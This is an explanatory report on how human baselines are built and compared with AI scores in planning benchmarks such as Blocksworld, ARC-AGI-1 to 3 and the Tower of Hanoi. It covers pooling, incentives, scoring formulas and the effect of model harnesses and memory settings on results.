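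Suggestions from GPT-4 did not clearly help people, however. In a second study, 49 people planned alone and 48 saw a plan from GPT-4, along with a warning that the AI could make mistakes. Of those who planned alone, 39 succeeded (80%), compared with 33 of those who saw a suggestion (69%), but the difference was not statistically significant. In an earlier, smaller study, the success rate was higher with suggestions, which came from the older InstructGPT-3. With a suggestion, 18 of 22 people succeeded (82%), compared with 17 of 23 who planned alone (74%). Two of the 22 submitted the model's suggestion as their own plan. It is unclear from these studies whether such suggestions help, hurt or make no difference.

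The second study is more useful as a check on the original baseline. The people who planned alone did much the same task as the first 50, with the same advice about pen and paper but higher pay and a larger bonus for success. Their success rate was 80%, very close to the original 78%. Together, the two groups produced 78 valid plans from 99 people, or 79%, with a 95% interval of about 70% to 86%. The baseline therefore looks fairly solid for Prolific users working on small problems under these conditions. Since each person attempted only one problem, the baseline does not measure how much individuals differ or how much they would improve with practice.

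### Later claims to have beaten the baseline

Other researchers have since reused the 78% as a general human score for Blocksworld. In *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*, Sel, Jia and Jin (2025) report that their prompting method, AoT+, exceeds human performance. The prompt contains worked examples of a search, including wrong turns, and each example ends with the steps that reach the goal. The examples also restate the blocks' positions at regular intervals, so the model does not have to work them out from all the earlier moves. With this prompt, GPT-4 and Claude each solved 82% of the problems, GPT-4o solved 73% and the largest Llama 3.1 model solved 77%.

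Sel and colleagues took their human baseline of 78% from the 2023 study and did not test any people themselves. That figure has an interval of 65% to 87%, so a four-point lead is too small to show that the models had overtaken people. The preparation also differed, since participants in 2023 saw a problem and its finished solution, while AoT+ shows the model how to search for one. People might also have planned better after seeing such a search written out. The result does support the narrower claim that a better prompt raised GPT-4 from 35% to 82% without any outside feedback.

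The paper also compares AoT+ with GPT-4 assisted by an external verifier, but its scores for that baseline may be wrong. It lists them as 82% on Blocksworld and 70% on Logistics. Valmeekam and colleagues reported the same percentages in 2023 as recovery rates, measured only on problems that GPT-4 had already failed. Sel and colleagues write that they ran the verifier system's code themselves, so the match could be a coincidence. If they took the figures from the earlier study, the correct total for Blocksworld would be about 88%, and AoT+ would have fallen short of the verifier system rather than matching it.

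Newer models have made the argument over a few points irrelevant for problems of this size. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* reports that in 2024 o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, solved 97.8% of the same 600 problems without a validator. This is far above the interval for the average Prolific participant. The model could try out plans in its reasoning tokens, but people also had paper and a free draft, so the conditions were closer than in the comparison with GPT-4.

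The same paper reports a score of 52.8% when the problems use misleading words, and a steep drop on 110 harder problems in ordinary wording. There is no human score for either. Models have since improved on the disguised problems as well. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested Gemini 3 Flash on four sets of PlanBench problems, including disguised Blocksworld. The model solved an average of 97% without any added planning system.

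### Problems with hundreds of blocks

The original problems are largely solved, so researchers have moved to much harder ones. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) introduced 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The Blocksworld tasks have between 5 and 477 blocks, and some plans have more than 1,000 steps. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and the plan validator VAL checked the plans. The conventional planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each task.

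| System | Tasks solved, of 360 | Blocksworld tasks solved, of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 34 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planner tested | 234 | 29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 35 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 21 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro also did well when random strings replaced all the meaningful names. It solved 231 tasks in that version, compared with 234 for Scorpion Maidu, which is unaffected by the change. In 2023, a similar change had reduced GPT-4's score on small Blocksworld problems to almost zero. Gemini often recognized Blocksworld from the structure of its rules, so familiarity may have helped it there. But it never identified four of the other domains, and in those it solved only seven fewer tasks in total than with the ordinary names.

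The study has no human baseline, and one would be hard to interpret for the largest Blocksworld tasks. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the required towers from the bottom up. This method always works and requires no looking ahead. With 477 blocks, it takes at most 4 × 476 = 1,904 steps, because at most 476 blocks have to come down, at most 476 have to go back up, and each of these moves takes two steps. A person could follow the same method on paper, but at ten seconds a step, 1,904 steps would take more than five hours. Someone who made an average of one mistake per thousand steps would have about a 15% chance of writing them all correctly.

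A baseline from people with pen and paper would therefore mostly measure patience and careful copying. That comparison is legitimate, since keeping such a long plan free of errors is part of what Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved. But a low human score would not mean that people couldn't see how to solve the problem. If participants could write code, the baseline would instead measure whether they can find a general method and program it. The method fits in a short program that would solve all 45 Blocksworld tasks, more than any model or planner in the study solved.

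The conventional planners are arguably the study's closest equivalent to a human baseline with professional tools, because specialists who need a plan for a large problem would normally run such a program. They are an imperfect substitute because a planner like Scorpion Maidu has to handle any domain it is given, whereas a specialist could notice that Blocksworld has an easy method and use it.

A human baseline would be more informative in domains where the difficulty is finding the plan. In Sokoban, the planner pushes boxes through a grid onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. People could attempt the smaller tasks in a reasonable time, although they would need a picture of the grid instead of the formal code the models received.

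## Which people, and which of their scores, stand for human performance

The Blocksworld baseline is easy to interpret because each person tried one problem and the score is the share who solved it. Other benchmarks have several human scores that are far apart. One is ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-1 tests finding rules more than planning, but it led to ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that do require planning, and both raise the same questions about whose score to use.

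Two people who tried the private evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) tested 1,729 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Those given the public evaluation puzzles averaged 64.2%, even with three tries at each. The choice of people probably explains most of the gap. The difference in puzzles is unlikely to explain it, because *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes the public set as generally easier. A model that scored 80% would be well above the Mechanical Turk baseline and well below the other.

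### Averages, pools and dropouts

About ten people tried each of the 400 public evaluation puzzles, so there are two ways to combine the results. One is to average the share of people who solved each puzzle. The other is to count a puzzle as solved if at least one person solved it.

| Tries allowed | Average success rate | Puzzles that at least one person solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% | 95.8% |
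| 2 | 60.2% | 97.8% |
| 3 | 64.2% | 98.8% |

The average estimates how likely a randomly chosen participant is to solve a randomly chosen puzzle. It hides large differences between people, since about 34% solved every puzzle they tried and 17% solved none. The pooled figure shows that almost every puzzle can be solved by someone. It would tend to rise with a larger group, even if no individual got better.

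Pooling raises machine scores too. Chollet and colleagues report that the best entry in the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved 20% of the private puzzles, while 49% of the puzzles were solved by at least one team. Comparing a pooled human score with a single model's score therefore gives people an advantage.

Researchers also have to decide how to count people who drop out. Of the 946 people who started on the evaluation puzzles, 242 left before finishing. LeGris and colleagues recalculated the average and got 55.9% when they counted every missing puzzle as a failure and 68.9% when they counted every one as a success. They consider both extremes unrealistic. Still, the 13-point range is more than three times the four-point lead that Sel and colleagues reported over the Blocksworld baseline.

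For tests in chemistry and biology, *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to justify any human statistic that is neither the mean nor the same measure they use for the model. The same rule would be a sensible default for planning tests. A median or a top score can be a good choice, but readers need to know why the testers chose it.

### Testing people on games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small turn-based games, which its developer, the ARC Prize Foundation, calls environments. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo the last action or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the actions do or how to win. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one that serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Players must discover the goal and the effects of their actions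 before they can plan properly, so the score reflects exploration as well as planning.

In the human study described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), members of the public came to a testing center in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. About ten people tried each game, and all results were first-run, meaning the players had never seen that game before. Each person had one attempt at a game. Staff prompted them to finish after 20 minutes, and they had to stop after 30. They could restart the current level at any time but could not return to a completed one. Some who had found a solution restarted the level to complete it more efficiently.

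A game was eligible for the benchmark only if at least two people independently completed every level. If fewer did, the developers revised it.

The paper reports 486 participants. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the post that released the data for the 25 public games, reports 458. Neither document explains the difference. The paper's figure covers 414 candidate games, many of which are not in the benchmark, so the post may have left out people who played only rejected games. The two counts may also have treated excluded sessions differently. The discrepancy matters little for the baselines, because each depends on the small group who played that game.

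The foundation did not select participants for skill, but they were all willing to spend 90 minutes on puzzles for money. This willingness may not have affected the scores much. In a similar study for ARC-AGI-2, the second set of grid puzzles, Chollet and colleagues found no clear relationship between performance and occupation, programming ability or experience with puzzles.

The general public would be a poor baseline for many professional planning tasks. If a company wants to know whether a model can plan the manufacture of metal parts, it should compare the model with expert machinists like those Hayes studied. Expert players would be the wrong baseline for a claim that a model can learn an unfamiliar game as well as an ordinary person.

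### How pay and exclusions affect the score

Participants received $115 to $140 for the session, plus $5 for each game they completed. On average, they got through about nine games. The bonus gave them a reason to try, but also a reason to give up on hard games. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes, so someone who spent 20 minutes on one hard game could have finished two easier ones in that time. Unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of only 5.9 minutes. Many people probably stopped long before they ran out of ideas, so their failures are weak evidence that they could not have solved the game.

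The foundation excluded a small number of sessions in which people rushed through games with little effort. It believes these people misunderstood the incentive, but some of them may have understood it, since a flat $5 per game rewards people for skipping hard games.

The definition of an attempt also tends to remove failures. An attempt must include more than 30 actions and last less than 30 minutes, which excludes people who gave up almost immediately and people who ran into the time limit. There are good reasons to ignore someone who opens a game and makes three moves, but the resulting success rate describes people who made a reasonable effort, while a model's run counts however badly it goes.

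### How the human baseline enters the AI's score

ARC-AGI-3 scores an AI by how many actions it needs compared with people. Only actions that affect the game count, so thinking is free for both. If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the number of actions the AI took to complete it, then

level score = min(1.15, (*h* / *a*)²)

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 100, the ratio is 0.1 and the score is 0.01, or 1%. If the AI takes 20 actions, it scores 25%. It scores zero on any level it does not complete.

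The paper's text caps the score for each level at 115%, but its formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 1.15², or about 132%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* confirms the 115% maximum. An AI reaches it by using about 7% fewer actions than the human baseline.

The score for a game is a weighted average of its level scores. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. An AI that completes only the first four levels can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however efficiently it plays. No game can score above 100%, so a bonus on one level can only make up for a weaker result on another level of the same game. The final score is the average over all games.

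The foundation squares the ratio to separate efficient players from inefficient ones. Without squaring, an AI that took twice as many actions as people would still get half the credit. Squaring is defensible, but it makes the percentages easy to misread. An AI that completed every level of every game with twice the baseline number of actions would score 25%, and someone who saw only that number might conclude that the AI had failed most of the games.

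### From the second-best player to the median

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the human baseline was the second-best of about ten first-time players, and the score for each level was capped at 100%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that ARC Prize left out the best player to avoid basing the standard on an unusually good run. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) reports that on April 14 the baseline became the median player and the cap rose to 115%.

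This median covers only the people who completed the level. If their number is even, the foundation uses the less efficient of the two middle players, so if four people complete a level, the baseline is the third-best.

To illustrate the effect of the change, suppose ten people try a level and five complete it. The table scores these players by the rules used for AI.

| Player | Actions | Score under the March rules (*h* = 30) | Score under the April rules (*h* = 40) |
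|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 20 | 100% | 115% |
| Second | 30 | 100% | 115% |
| Third | 40 | 56% | 100% |
| Fourth | 60 | 25% | 44% |
| Fifth | 80 | 14% | 25% |
| The other five | Did not complete it | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all ten | | 30% | 40% |

The new rules raise the scores of players in the middle, but a group whose own median defines 100% still averages only 40%, because half of its members did not complete the level and the median excludes them. The real change was much smaller than in this example. ARC Prize reports that it raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI.

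The change made no difference on some of the hardest levels. If only two or three people complete a level, the second-best player is also the median player. This happened on the final level of five of the 25 public games. In another game, all ten players completed the final level, so its baseline moved from the second-best player to the sixth. The change therefore helped least on the levels that the fewest people completed, and final levels carry the most weight.

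ARC Prize gives two reasons for the new rules. First, on at least one level, an unlucky early choice made the most efficient route impossible. With the second-best player as the standard, one such choice could dominate the score. Second, extra efficiency earned nothing under the old cap, so a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one could still score below 100%.

Critics had argued more broadly that the second-best of ten paid puzzle solvers is not an ordinary person, and that squaring exaggerates the gap between people and AI. They also objected to reports that humans scored 100% while AI scored below 1%, as leading models did at launch. The human figure counts games that at least two people completed, while the AI figure measures efficiency against the baseline. The Decoder similarly warned readers that the benchmark did not measure people and machines on the same scale.

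The change only partly answers the first objection. The median finisher is more typical than the second-best player, but is still someone who succeeded. In 15 of the 25 public games, fewer than half of the players completed the final level, so the median of everyone who tried would be a person who never finished. That person would have no action count for a completed level to divide by, which is a practical reason to use only finishers. Using only finishers also makes the human baseline harder to match than the average participant. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported in September 2026 that this model had used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, which means it had beaten the median of the people who completed those levels.

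The baseline is also a composite, because the foundation calculates it separately for each level. The median player on level 2 may be a different person from the median player on level 6, so there may be nobody in the study who played a whole game at the baseline's pace.

### How 42% and 100% can both be true

The claim that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 means that at least two people completed each game. The public data also include every playthrough, so it is possible to calculate how often individuals succeeded. Adding up the results for the 25 public games gives 145 complete solves in 342 plays:

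145 / 342 ≈ 0.42

About 42% of playthroughs reached the end. One game accounts for 54 of the playthroughs but only 15 of the completions. If every game has equal weight, the average completion rate is 45%.

| Measure | Result for the public games |
|---|---|
| Games that at least two people completed | 25 of 25 |
| Games that at least five people completed | 16 of 25 |
| Games that at least half of the players completed | 10 of 25 |
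| Playthroughs that completed the game | 145 of 342 |

All four rows describe the same people playing the same games. The first row pools a panel of players, which makes it similar to a best-of-ten score, or strictly a second-best-of-ten score because two people have to succeed. If each player has the same chance *p* of completing a game, and the players do not affect one another, the chance that at least two out of ten complete it is

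1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ − 10*p*(1 − *p*)⁹

If each person has a 42% chance of solving a game, the game has about a 96% chance of passing. A game that 80% of people fail would still pass about 62% of the time, and one that 90% fail would pass about 26% of the time. The foundation could also revise a game that failed and test it again. So the 100% figure was a condition for including a game. It shows that people without special training can solve the games, which is what the foundation wanted to establish, but it is weak evidence of how well any one person would do.

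A model can get a similar boost from repeated attempts. Pass@10, the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, is therefore more comparable to the human panel result than a single-attempt score is. The comparison is still imperfect, because ten people bring a wider range of ideas than ten runs of one model might.

The 42% figure gives no credit for partial progress, although many people came close to finishing. In the game bp35, only two of 14 players completed all nine levels, but another four completed eight. Under the AI scoring rules, those four could have earned up to 36/45, or 80%, depending on their efficiency. People also had a reason to abandon hard games, so the completion rate might have been higher with stronger incentives to continue.

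For other reasons, 42% may be too high for the benchmark as a whole. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the public games are intentionally easier than the 110 private ones. The foundation also chose games partly by these players' results, so some difficult games may have passed because two unusually good players happened to try them, and a new group might do worse on them. Testing a second group after the selection would remove this bias.

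### The same problem in ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 uses colored grids like those in ARC-AGI-1, but its puzzles are harder. The foundation tested 407 people in 90-minute sessions, paying them $115 to $150 plus $5 for each correct puzzle. A puzzle passed the first round of selection only if at least two people had solved at least part of it within two attempts. Nearly a third of the puzzles have more than one test grid, so solving part of a puzzle was sometimes easier than solving all of it. A later check required each puzzle in the evaluation sets to have been solved in full by two people.

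The study produced several figures that could be taken as the human score. Chollet and colleagues report that people solved 62% of all the test grids they attempted, including grids from puzzles that were not selected for the final set. After selection, the success rate was 66% counted by test grid and 75% averaged by puzzle. The foundation also reports 100%, because at least two people solved each puzzle.

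The dispute began with the leaderboard's human score of 100% for ARC-AGI-2. That score came from a panel whose members each tried only some of the puzzles, whereas the 98% for ARC-AGI-1 was the score of one person who had tried all the private puzzles. A reader comparing the two scores could easily think that ARC-AGI-2 was slightly easier for people. Using a chart in the paper, critics estimated that the average individual's score on the leaderboard puzzles was only about 50%.

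Others have also changed the description of the panel when repeating the result. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on these benchmarks, states that "expert panels" solved all the tasks and that the average individual scored 60%. Chollet and colleagues describe the testers as non-experts from the general public. Calling them experts makes the result seem to show what specialists can do, rather than what ordinary people can do together.

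A model that scored 80% on ARC-AGI-2 would be below the human panel and above the average individual. Either comparison could be useful, but a headline calling the model "below human level" would be misleading unless it mentioned the panel. People had two attempts, so the comparison is fairer if the model also gets two, but their scores don't measure how often people are right the first time.

### Instructions and practice

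Instructions can change a human baseline even when the people and the questions stay the same. *HumanVQA* tested people on 960 questions about images. They answered 66.9% correctly when they saw an image for 80 milliseconds and got the question afterward, and 81.0% when they read the question first and could look for as long as they liked. Of the 20 models in the study, 13 beat the lower human score and six beat the higher one. Much of the difference between the human scores came from viewing time, but knowing the question in advance added 5.2 points even with unlimited viewing time.

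Practice can have a similar effect. In the nested-grammar test, models caught up with the trained human participants once Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt. Not every comparison needs to include training, but if people get a tutorial, a model should get comparable help, such as the solved example in the Blocksworld study.

LeGris and colleagues required participants to solve a practice puzzle and pass a quiz about the instructions before they could begin. These steps prevent failures caused by misunderstanding the controls, but they may also remove people who would have done badly on the puzzles. The ARC-AGI-3 study instead gave people and AI the same short prompt, which told them that they were playing a game and should try to win, plus a list of the available actions. The first level of each game provided practice for both.

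ARC Prize also used only first-run results. It had collected data from online volunteers in a preview of ARC-AGI-3, but excluded that data from standardized scoring because some people might have played anonymously before logging in. Even in the controlled study, though, players gained experience from one game to the next. By the ninth game of a session, a player would have known to test each key and to expect new rules on later levels. A model that starts each game with no memory of the others cannot benefit in this way.

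Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, collected another set of human results on the 25 public games, for a different purpose. Their 64 participants, recruited through Prolific, learned the controls in a tutorial and had to pass an attention check. They then played while thinking aloud, and were told to put detailed explanations ahead of speed. The dataset contains 144 successful playthroughs, averaging about 950 actions each.

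These recordings are useful for studying how people discover rules, but they would make a poor baseline. The success rate is 100% because the researchers included only successes. The action counts come from people who had no reason to hurry and talked as they played, which may have changed how they planned.

Models can also have prior practice. The foundation found that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct color code for ARC puzzles, in which 3 stands for green and 6 for magenta, although the prompt neither explained the code nor mentioned ARC. This strongly suggests that the model had seen many such puzzles in training. Most of the people in the human studies were probably new to them. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation made the private games different from the public ones so that practice on the public games would help less.

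## Matching tools and memory between people and models

Testers decide what a model may write down, look up and run during a test, although they can't undo its earlier practice. To give people comparable conditions, they must decide which human aids correspond to reasoning tokens, saved notes, code and a planning program. None of these matches is exact, and the differences favor the model in some cases and people in others. A few aids do so much of the planning that the score no longer measures the planner's own ability.

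### Four aids and their human counterparts

Reasoning tokens partly resemble both silent thought and notes on paper. They are more exact than human memory because text that a model wrote thousands of words earlier stays unchanged. But they are more limited than paper. A person can draw the blocks, erase one and return to the drawing the next day, while reasoning tokens form a single stream of text that some harnesses delete as soon as the model has acted. Whether they count as thought or notes, the model does its own planning. Testers who can't decide which comparison is fairer can collect human scores with and without paper and see whether the result changes.

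Saved notes carry information from one model call to the next, much as a notebook does for a person. Banning notes can affect a model more than a person, however. A person without a notebook still remembers the problem, the plan and roughly what went wrong last time, while a model that gets neither notes nor the earlier conversation has no record of anything it has done.

A fair comparison also depends on who writes the notes. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that saves confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files it can still read after earlier text has left its context window. The agent had to learn what these notes contain, so they count as a planning aid. If a developer had written them after playing the games, they would be closer to coaching.

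Running code changes a planning task more than taking notes does, because code can track a position without slips and can also search. Suppose a game has five keys and a model has written a program that accurately simulates the game. There are 5 + 5² + … + 5⁶ = 19,530 possible sequences of one to six key presses. At 1,000 steps per second, the minimum speed that *ARC-AGI-3* gives for the benchmark's own game engine, the program could try them all in about 20 seconds. People who look four to six moves ahead do so only by ignoring most of the possible sequences.

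If a model can run code, the matching tool for people is a computer with a programming language, which most people can't use. Testers could recruit programmers, but then the baseline would no longer represent the general public. Whether the model or its code does the planning depends on what the code does. A script that tracks where each block is serves the same purpose as a drawing. If the script searches for a solution, it produces the plan itself, although the model still had to understand the rules well enough to write the script.

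A conventional planner such as Scorpion Maidu does the planning for whoever uses it. In the study by Corrêa and colleagues, the tasks were already written in the formal language that such planners take as input, so a model or person who ran Scorpion Maidu and copied its answers would have outscored GPT-5.

When a problem is described in ordinary words, the model must also translate it into actions and preconditions, and a mistake can produce a flawless plan for the wrong problem. People do similar work when they use scheduling software. They decide which jobs to include, how long each takes and which must wait for others, and the software calculates the timetable. But scheduling software has forms and charts for people who don't program, while a conventional planner expects formal code. Giving members of the public the same planner as the model would therefore not give them equivalent help.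 A fairer match would give people software they can use and credit each score to the person or model together with the software.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, set off a long argument about how much a model should have to write out without tools. The researchers gave four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, to models trained to reason at length, and made each puzzle larger step by step. The prompt explained the rules and asked for the complete list of moves, which a simulator then checked. The models had up to 64,000 tokens but could not run code. Each model tried each size of puzzle 25 times.

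Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disc puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. Its accuracy then collapsed, reaching zero by ten discs, which take 1,023 moves. The models also wrote less reasoning as they approached the size at which they failed, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting a correct algorithm in the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models were fundamentally weak at carrying out exact sequences of logical steps.

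The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* by Alex Lawsen, who listed the model Claude Opus as a co-author. It objected that long solutions did not fit within the output limit and that models sometimes stopped on purpose, noting that the pattern continued. It also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles the models failed had no solution, because six or more pairs can't cross under the rules in a boat that holds three. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program to print the solution for 15 discs. They did this accurately in under 5,000 tokens, although the full list has 32,767 moves.

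The objection about impossible puzzles is correct, but output limits explain less of the collapse than they seem to. If a move takes about ten tokens, ten discs need about 10,000 tokens. Even a model that wrote the list of moves twice, once in its reasoning and once in its answer, would use less than a third of its allowance. The limit makes success impossible at 13 discs, where a single list takes about 82,000 tokens, but the collapse came earlier. Lawsen later said the reply had begun as a joke and contained mathematical mistakes.

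The successful program also doesn't prove that the models could plan. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model has probably seen many solutions and may have reproduced one. The same is true of a person who took such a course.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked models to solve the tower in stages rather than all at once. The models still began to fail at around eight discs, but on river crossings that had solutions, they succeeded with more than 100 pairs. In *Thinking Isn't an Illusion* (2025), Song, Yue and Zhang gave models a Python interpreter and a scratchpad. With these tools, the reasoning models consistently did better than similar models not trained in long reasoning. Apple's researchers had not found this advantage on the hardest puzzles.

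Meyerson and colleagues went much further in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They used the small model GPT-4.1 mini to complete a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their software prompted the model for one move at a time, included the current position and the strategy in every prompt, and chose each move by a vote across several calls. The model therefore never had to find the strategy or remember where the discs were. The reliable execution is impressive, but the people who wrote the prompt had already done the planning.

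Apple's researchers did not test people, so a comparison requires some guesswork about how they would do.

| Rule | What a person would mainly need | Likely result for people |
|---|---|---|
| Name every move with nothing to write on | A clear mental picture of the discs | Many would fail at about five discs |
| Write out every move on paper | Patience and accurate copying | Good with five discs, much worse with ten |
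| Move real discs | Patience and the right pattern | Most who know the pattern would finish ten discs |
| Write a program | Programming experience | High for programmers, close to zero for everyone else |

The second rule is closest to Apple's test, because the models could keep written drafts. If each move has the same chance *p* of being right, the chance of a perfect list is *p* to the power of the number of moves. Someone who gets 99% of moves right has a 73% chance of success with five discs, 8% with eight and almost none with ten. At 99.9% accuracy, the chance with ten discs is 36%. A small, steady error rate can therefore cause a sharp collapse in success, even if the planner never stops understanding the puzzle.

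That probably isn't the whole explanation for the models, since they also cut their reasoning short. But a person asked to write 1,023 moves by hand might well describe the pattern and stop too, and the simulator would score that as a failure. The same solution would be much easier with real discs, because the position is always visible. At two seconds a move, ten discs would take about 34 minutes.

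As with the largest Blocksworld tasks, the written list mostly tests careful copying, and the program mostly tests knowledge of the method. It therefore isn't fair to compare a model that fails at the list with people who succeed using real discs, or a model that succeeds using a program with people who had only paper.

### How ARC-AGI-3 handled a model's memory

ARC-AGI-3, whose players must discover the rules and the goal themselves, led to a similar dispute about memory. At launch in March 2026, the official test gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. A model replied with an action, and its whole reply carried over to the next turn, so it could leave itself notes. *ARC-AGI-3* lists scores of 0.50% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, 0.40% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.20% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 0.10% for xAI's Grok 4.20. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*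 gives 0.43% for OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.5, and 0.18% for Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.7.

The ARC Prize Foundation knew that a different harness could change these scores greatly. Before launch, it had outside researchers build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested those harnesses on the full public set. A team at Duke University let the model run Python code on the record of everything it had seen and done. This raised Opus 4.6's score on a variant of the game TR87 from 0% to 97.1%. On BP35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

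The foundation drew two conclusions from this. The first was that models could handle receiving each frame as text, since Opus 4.6 had a nearly perfect score on TR87 in that format. This is reasonable for TR87, but the harness let the model examine the grid with code, which may have made up for not having the picture that people see. The second was that a harness built on familiar games does not carry over to new ones. The evidence for this is mixed, because the harness failed to carry over to BP35 but did carry over to TR87, which was not one of the three games the researchers had worked on. BP35 is also one of the games that few people finished.

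OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argued that the official harness understated what its models could do. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes that went with them, but it had to work out the game again on every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, the model could see at most about 42 frames. Successful players in the study by Liu and colleagues took about 950 actions per game. A model that took that many would have lost access to most of its earlier moves long before the end.

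OpenAI changed two settings. With retained reasoning, the model keeps its earlier private reasoning. With compaction, the software summarizes a conversation that has grown too long instead of cutting off the beginning. With both changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a better score, but it also uses these settings in its own products, and neither setting contains any information about the games.

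The improved model scored 38.3%, which was still worse than the people in the study. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. This is the most useful human figure for comparison because it covers everyone who played, including those who gave up, under the same scoring rules.

François Chollet, the co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted much of OpenAI's argument. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he considers general settings fair if they are open to all users and the developer did not create them for the benchmark. He saw "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but found this acceptable as long as they report the settings and the cost clearly. The comparison in the headline was weaker, because Anthropic's Opus 5 had scored 30.2% on the official leaderboard,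 which uses only hidden games, while OpenAI's 38.3% came from the easier public ones.

### Two scores for the same model

ARC Prize now reports results with two harnesses, which its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes. The standard harness carries forward notes that the model selects. The provider adapter preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations, much as OpenAI had recommended.

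GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. These are its best scores with each harness, and they came from different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. ARC Prize also published the scores for each level.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
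| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning helped a lot with the standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter. One likely explanation is that under the standard harness, the model didn't have its earlier reasoning and had to work out the game again before every move, which it did more reliably when it reasoned more. With the adapter, it could build on what it had already worked out. The scores with the adapter were also so close to the maximum that there was little room to improve.

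Astra almost certainly had the adapter when it beat the human baseline on 96% of levels, because a model that efficient would score well above 62.7%. ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote down a game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the position and plan its moves. Participants in the human study had no external tools, so they had to keep any rules they worked out in their heads.

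By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46%. It gives one score per model and does not name the harness. Its score for GPT-6, 99.95%, matches the result with the adapter, which suggests that the other high scores also come from adapters. Some of these models score far lower with the standard harness, but the list does not show those scores.

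*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results the foundation released on December 4, gives both scores for two of these models and the standard score for a third.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 points |
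| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Probably 97.7% | About 16.5 points |

The choice of harness changes which model comes first. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra with the adapter. The choice also changes how the models compare with people, because all four reach or come close to the maximum score with the adapter but lose between a fifth and a half of the available score with the standard harness.

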